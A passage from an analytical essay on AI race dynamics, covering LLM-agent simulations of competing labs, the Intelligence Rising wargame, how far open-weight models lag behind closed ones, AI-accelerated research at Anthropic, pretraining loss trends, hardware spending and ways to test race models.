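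The coding step affected the results. Cooperation was the most common outcome in six of the twelve combinations of laboratory and prompt, but in nine when a different model wrote the code. Many of these were near-ties between cooperative and neutral strategies, so small changes in the code were enough to change which was most common. A takeover here means that one attitude has spread to all 12 agents. The agents still have equal scores on average, so no single agent has won everything.

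### Four companies, each played by its own model

The simulated race to AGI from the first section, a 2026 proof of concept, gives the players more to do. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, investing, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's reputation. Companies can also send each other short messages.

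Companies and their home countries have computing power, capital and influence. They also have scores from 0 to 100 for four values: how far ahead they look, how transparent they are, how much risk they tolerate and how democratic they are. Each score can change by at most five points a year. Panels of three language models check the proposed actions, judge how well each company has behaved, rate the world's prosperity and update the countries' scores. Some runs include a scheduled event, such as partial nationalisation of computing power, new tariffs on AI hardware or a breakthrough in understanding how AI models work.

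The developers report that the breakthrough encouraged transparency, while nationalisation encouraged companies to hoard resources. Runs in which companies used the messages had higher prosperity scores. Claude's company improved most relative to its starting point. No company achieved a dominant win, which the developers define as scoring at least twice as much as the runner-up.

These findings rest on a few dozen runs of three turns each, spread over four scenarios and several ways of scoring. Companies have little time to achieve a dominant win in three years when investments return 10 percent a year, so the lack of one is weak evidence of balance. Changing how much the total score depends on good behaviour changed how the companies played. The judging panels were made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which may favour answers like their own, and three of the four players came from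 the same families. The companies always told the truth about their actions, so the simulation can't yet show whether they would still cooperate if some of them lied. The developers call for longer runs and statistical analysis.

### Intelligence Rising

Human players lie without being told to. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams usually play the United States, China and one technology company from each country. In each turn, which covers two years, a team takes up to two actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among technologies, openly or in secret.

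Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Existing groups booked the other 38. University courses, training programmes and student groups booked half of those, and the remaining groups included seven think tanks or charities, four AI companies and two insurers. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI or AI policy or was training to do so. Most of the players came from Europe and the United States, so China's behaviour in the games largely reflects how Westerners imagine China would act.

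Dice help decide elections, cyberattacks and whether the final AI is safe. A facilitator judges everything else, including whether an invented action works. Some apparent findings result from these rulings and the game's design. Governments nearly always reacted too slowly, but the designers had set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Nationalisation was easier for China than for the United States, but facilitators made the American team pass extra checks first.

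Companies typically sided with their own government, and Chinese players often behaved as a single team without being told to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often these blocs formed. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, which is a balanced outcome by this section's measure. That outcome was dangerous because each team then rolled separately for the safety of its AI, and a single failure led to a bad ending. If each AI had an 80 percent chance of being safe, two would both be safe 64 percent of the time, and three would all be safe only 51 percent of the time.

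Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them in secret. Cooperation was most likely when governments imposed it by taking over companies or forming partnerships with them. Treaties worked best when players had recognised the danger early, spent several turns building trust and agreed on how to verify compliance. Deals made under time pressure near the end usually failed. Some groups paused before building the most advanced AI, which often led to better endings. But no team that had such a system delayed deploying it because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game.

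### Neglected moves and missing probabilities

A formal model contains only the moves its author thought of. In Sytsma's model, the follower can restrict the leader's access to chips but can't bomb a data centre, and theft is just one part of a fixed rate of diffusion. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams that were behind stole the leader's AI in the last turn, or attacked to stop the leader from deploying it. Others signed a treaty against further research and carried on in secret. An analyst who had left such moves out of a model would learn from a single game that a determined rival might try them.

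The number of games in which a move appears is a poor guide to its real probability. Even if the 43 games had been independent, a choice that never occurred in them could still have a true rate of nearly 7 percent among similar players. The games were not independent, because the same three people ran them and shared lessons between games. They also helped design the game and wrote up the results. They completed a record form for only 17 games and relied partly on memory for the rest.

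A larger sample would shrink the 7 percent, but the data would still come from people playing in a workshop for a few hours. A real president could lose an election or a war by delaying a finished system, or kill people by deploying an unsafe one. Nobody knows how much more or less cautious these risks would make a leader, and we can't find out by running more games.

Analysts can still use the exercise to improve the formal models. For example, they could add a last-minute attack to Sytsma's equations and calculate how large a lead must be before the follower prefers attacking to falling further behind.

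## What measurements say about the quantities that decide the outcome

Races played out as games can suggest moves to add to Sytsma's equations, but they cannot supply the numbers. Sytsma advises governments to track the strength of the feedbacks as well as the milestones AI has passed. He suggests measuring how fast AI is deployed, how intense hardware investment is and how much models learn from use. In this section, an outcome is balanced if the follower's AI ends up about as capable as the leader's, and winner-take-all if the leader's AI pulls so far ahead that the follower's hardly matters.

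### How many months followers trail

One common measure of diffusion is how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open-weight models are now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

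Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Such a lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so the choice of measurement date can easily change the result by a month. The lags at release show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

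Other measures give longer lags. *The state of open source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) averages the lag over 18 benchmarks and finds that it has stayed almost constant at just under five months. For cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) likens the best open-weight model to closed models from half a year earlier.

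Chinese developers look closer when the gap is given as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. By October it was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. But in a joint American and British test of hacking ability in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

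Part of the difference is that scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. If one model solves 98 percent of the problems and another solves 95 percent, the gap is 3 points, but the second model fails two and a half times as often. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history, because every benchmark suits the models of its own era.

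### A steady lag with accelerating progress

The lag in months has stayed within a fairly narrow range, but the capability gap may still have changed. If a follower is always four months behind, the gap equals the leader's progress over those four months, so it doubles when the leader's speed doubles.

The evaluator METR measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks that models can handle used to double every seven months, and has doubled about every three and a half months in more recent models. The table applies several doubling times to Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months.

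| Leader's task length doubles every | Leader's task length as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 |
| 3.5 months | 2.4 |
| 2 months | 4.6 |

Mozilla's own estimate is that closed models double every 5.5 months, which gives the second row, and that open models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continue, the lag can't stay constant, because open models would catch up in about 11 months.

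The lag is also weak evidence of how much a follower copies. A follower that did research at the leader's speed and copied nothing would stay the same number of months behind. Gan's diffusion rate, which closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month, would leave a follower with no research of its own about nine months behind. At that rate, a follower 4.4 months behind would be producing a little over half of its progress itself. To separate copying from the follower's own research, researchers would have to observe what happens when copying becomes harder, for instance after a developer stops rivals from training on its models' outputs.

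### Whether AI research feeds on itself

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's main calculation puts the speedup in Anthropic's model improvement at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence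 that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so she guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

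That is a large effect, but it may not be enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cotra reasons that the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. The September figures from Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback at no more than about 60 percent of the strength needed for acceleration to sustain itself. At 60 percent, each gain in the simplest kind of loop would lead to another 60 percent as large, and so on, for a total of two and a half times the original gain. Speed could therefore double even if the feedback is too weak for acceleration to sustain itself.

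Davidson (2026) uses a similar test in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs to get a ratio, r. Once AI has automated software research, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, even with a fixed stock of hardware, and slows down if r is below 1.

Estimates of r may be too high, because some new algorithms only help in larger training runs, and an explosion would leave little extra compute for such runs. In Davidson's made-up example, new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient in a larger run but only 2.5 times as efficient at the old size. If research inputs had tripled, using the lower figure would reduce r from 1.1 to 0.83. He expects the real correction to be small, but if r is close to 1, even a small correction could change the forecast.

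### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed this loss for OpenAI's models in November, even though the disclosure shows competitors where the company stands. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress.

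*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the four years before.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the decline came from OpenAI applying a two-year backlog of research all at once, after failing to scale up pretraining during that time. If so, the decline should slow when the backlog runs out, whereas it should continue or get steeper if AI-driven research is the cause. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists possible measurement problems, including the small amount of test data and a change in how the models split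 text into tokens.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted the same omission.

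Broader capability indexes do not have the sharp break that OpenAI's loss has. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI, which produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, looked for an earlier acceleration on four measures and did not find one on all of them, since a single straight line fitted one measure best.

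### Faster progress is not the same as a self-feeding gap

Suppose the leader and the follower both gain two index points a month and the follower is four months behind, so the gap is eight points. If both double their speed and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 16 points and stays there. This widening isn't self-reinforcing, because that would require the leader's speed advantage to grow as its lead grew.

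So far, the record of the leading American developers suggests the opposite. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, separates AI progress by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, which put the company ahead. Anthropic's models sped up similarly only in late 2025, and the company then took the lead. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both did it by scaling up the same kind of reinforcement learning. If so, Anthropic's acceleration may be partly diffusion, which would also cast doubt on METR's 80 percent.

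Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026, and that Google was closer to them than at any time since February. Anthropic was still within its rivals' reach after a year of doubled speed. These three companies have plenty of money and chips, so their results are weaker evidence about countries that have neither.

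### Who can pay for the hardware

Revenue is only part of what pays for AI hardware. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Sytsma puts cloud companies' infrastructure spending at $410 billion a year, about six times as much. Much of that money probably comes from other businesses, investors and lenders, so a follower with a rich backer can buy chips without a successful model.

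Ownership of computing power by firm and country is hard to interpret because developers rent much of what they use. The three largest cloud companies have most of the market, but their customers include competing developers, and a data centre may be in a different country from both its owner and the developer using it. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose dividing the computing power a country controls by all the computing power it uses, but they do not calculate this ratio for any country.

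American developers' lead in hardware has not given them an equally lasting lead in models. Bloomberg Intelligence describes them as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips while Chinese developers economise, yet Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones on most measures. The chip shortage could still limit Chinese deployment, because serving a model to millions of customers takes far more chips than matching its test scores.

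The estimated strength of the reinvestment loop depends on what spending is compared with. Sytsma compares it with national income, which puts today's reinvestment rate at about 0.004. If technology leads fade by 15 percent a year and hardware leads by 20 percent, his inequality for binding hardware makes parity unstable only when β, the strength of learning from deployment, is above 7. His range for β stops at 1, so the loop would be negligible at today's spending.

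But the growth of a hardware stock depends on spending relative to the hardware already installed. If the installed hardware were worth $1 trillion, spending $410 billion a year would increase it by 41 percent in the first year. A country with 10 percent more income that spent the same share of it on hardware would add 45 percent, at least at first. The reinvestment rate would then be 0.41, a hundred times as high. Even allowing for the extra spending a larger stock needs to keep growing at the same pace, a β of about 0.07 would be enough to make parity unstable. To estimate the loop, researchers therefore need yearly figures for each country's installed AI hardware as well as its spending.

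### Whether wider use improves the models

A developer could directly measure how much a model learns from deployment by training two versions with the same compute, one with user data and one without. Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, the better data came from broader scraping and better filtering of public text, which a developer with no customers could also do.

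Market history also counts against a very large effect. OpenAI's models dominated spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, but Anthropic later overtook the company. Open-weight developers don't automatically receive usage records when other companies host their models. If those records were essential, open-weight models should be falling steadily further behind, but the lags above don't show that. The comparison is imperfect because open-weight developers can train on the outputs of closed models, and so benefit indirectly from those models' users. AI agents may also produce more useful records than the chatbots of 2023 did, since it is often clear whether an agent completed its task.

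The next table lists the findings that would point to each outcome, if the other quantities stayed the same.

| Quantity | Convergence | Lasting bounded gap | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | The lag shrinks faster than progress speeds up | The lag and the speed of progress both level off | The lag holds or grows while progress keeps accelerating |
| AI research feedback | Followers improve faster than the leader | The leader's extra speed disappears while it is still ahead | The leader's extra speed grows with its lead |
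| Hardware | The leader's share of computing power falls towards an equal share | Its share levels off | Its share keeps rising as its income rises |
| Deployment | Extra use brings no measurable improvement | Early use helps, but further use adds little | Extra use keeps helping, and the leader has more of it |

### How to test a model of the race

The first test is to reproduce past technology races from their early years. The modeller should choose the cases in advance, include leads that lasted and leads that faded, and hide the later data while setting the parameters. Smartphones can't be used to test Sytsma's model because he used their spread to set how deployment leads decay.

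In his equations, once the head starts have faded, the gap between leader and follower can shrink towards zero or grow, but the follower cannot overtake the leader. Yet the United States overtook Britain in income per person around 1900, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI. The equations can reproduce such a reversal only if the modeller gives the follower a new advantage from outside the model, which amounts to assuming the result.

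The second test is to publish a prediction of next year's gaps. In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on an Artificial Analysis index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December. He doubted the result because the average over 18 benchmarks was flat. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days, though on a different index from the same firm. A forecast should name the index and the date, and its author should compare it with the guess that the lag will not change.

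If the technology gap is large, one year of data can be enough to narrow Sytsma's range for technology feedback. Under that range, and ignoring learning from deployment, a technology ratio of 2.7 would move to between 2.1 and 5.2 within a year, so even a rough measurement would rule out much of the range. A lead of 10 percent would move to between 7 and 17 percent, and a measurement error of five percentage points either way would hide most of the difference.

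The third test is to give models with different structures the same data. Clancy and Naugle describe a model in which chips, electricity, water and skilled workers each limit a country's AI, and rivals can attack any of them. They expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve as a country reaches these limits, whereas the gaps in Sytsma's model can grow forever. Their model is still a diagram of causes without numbers, so someone would have to turn it into equations before it could be tested this way.

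Different model structures can also give similar results for a long time. In the toy example from the first section, the runaway gap and the bounded gap were almost the same after ten years. Comparing followers at different distances from the leader could distinguish the two versions with only a few years of data. A follower whose income is a tenth below the leader's loses ground at about 1.5 percent a year in both versions, but one that starts 2.7 times poorer than the leader loses ground at about 15 percent a year in the runaway version and holds its position in the bounded one.
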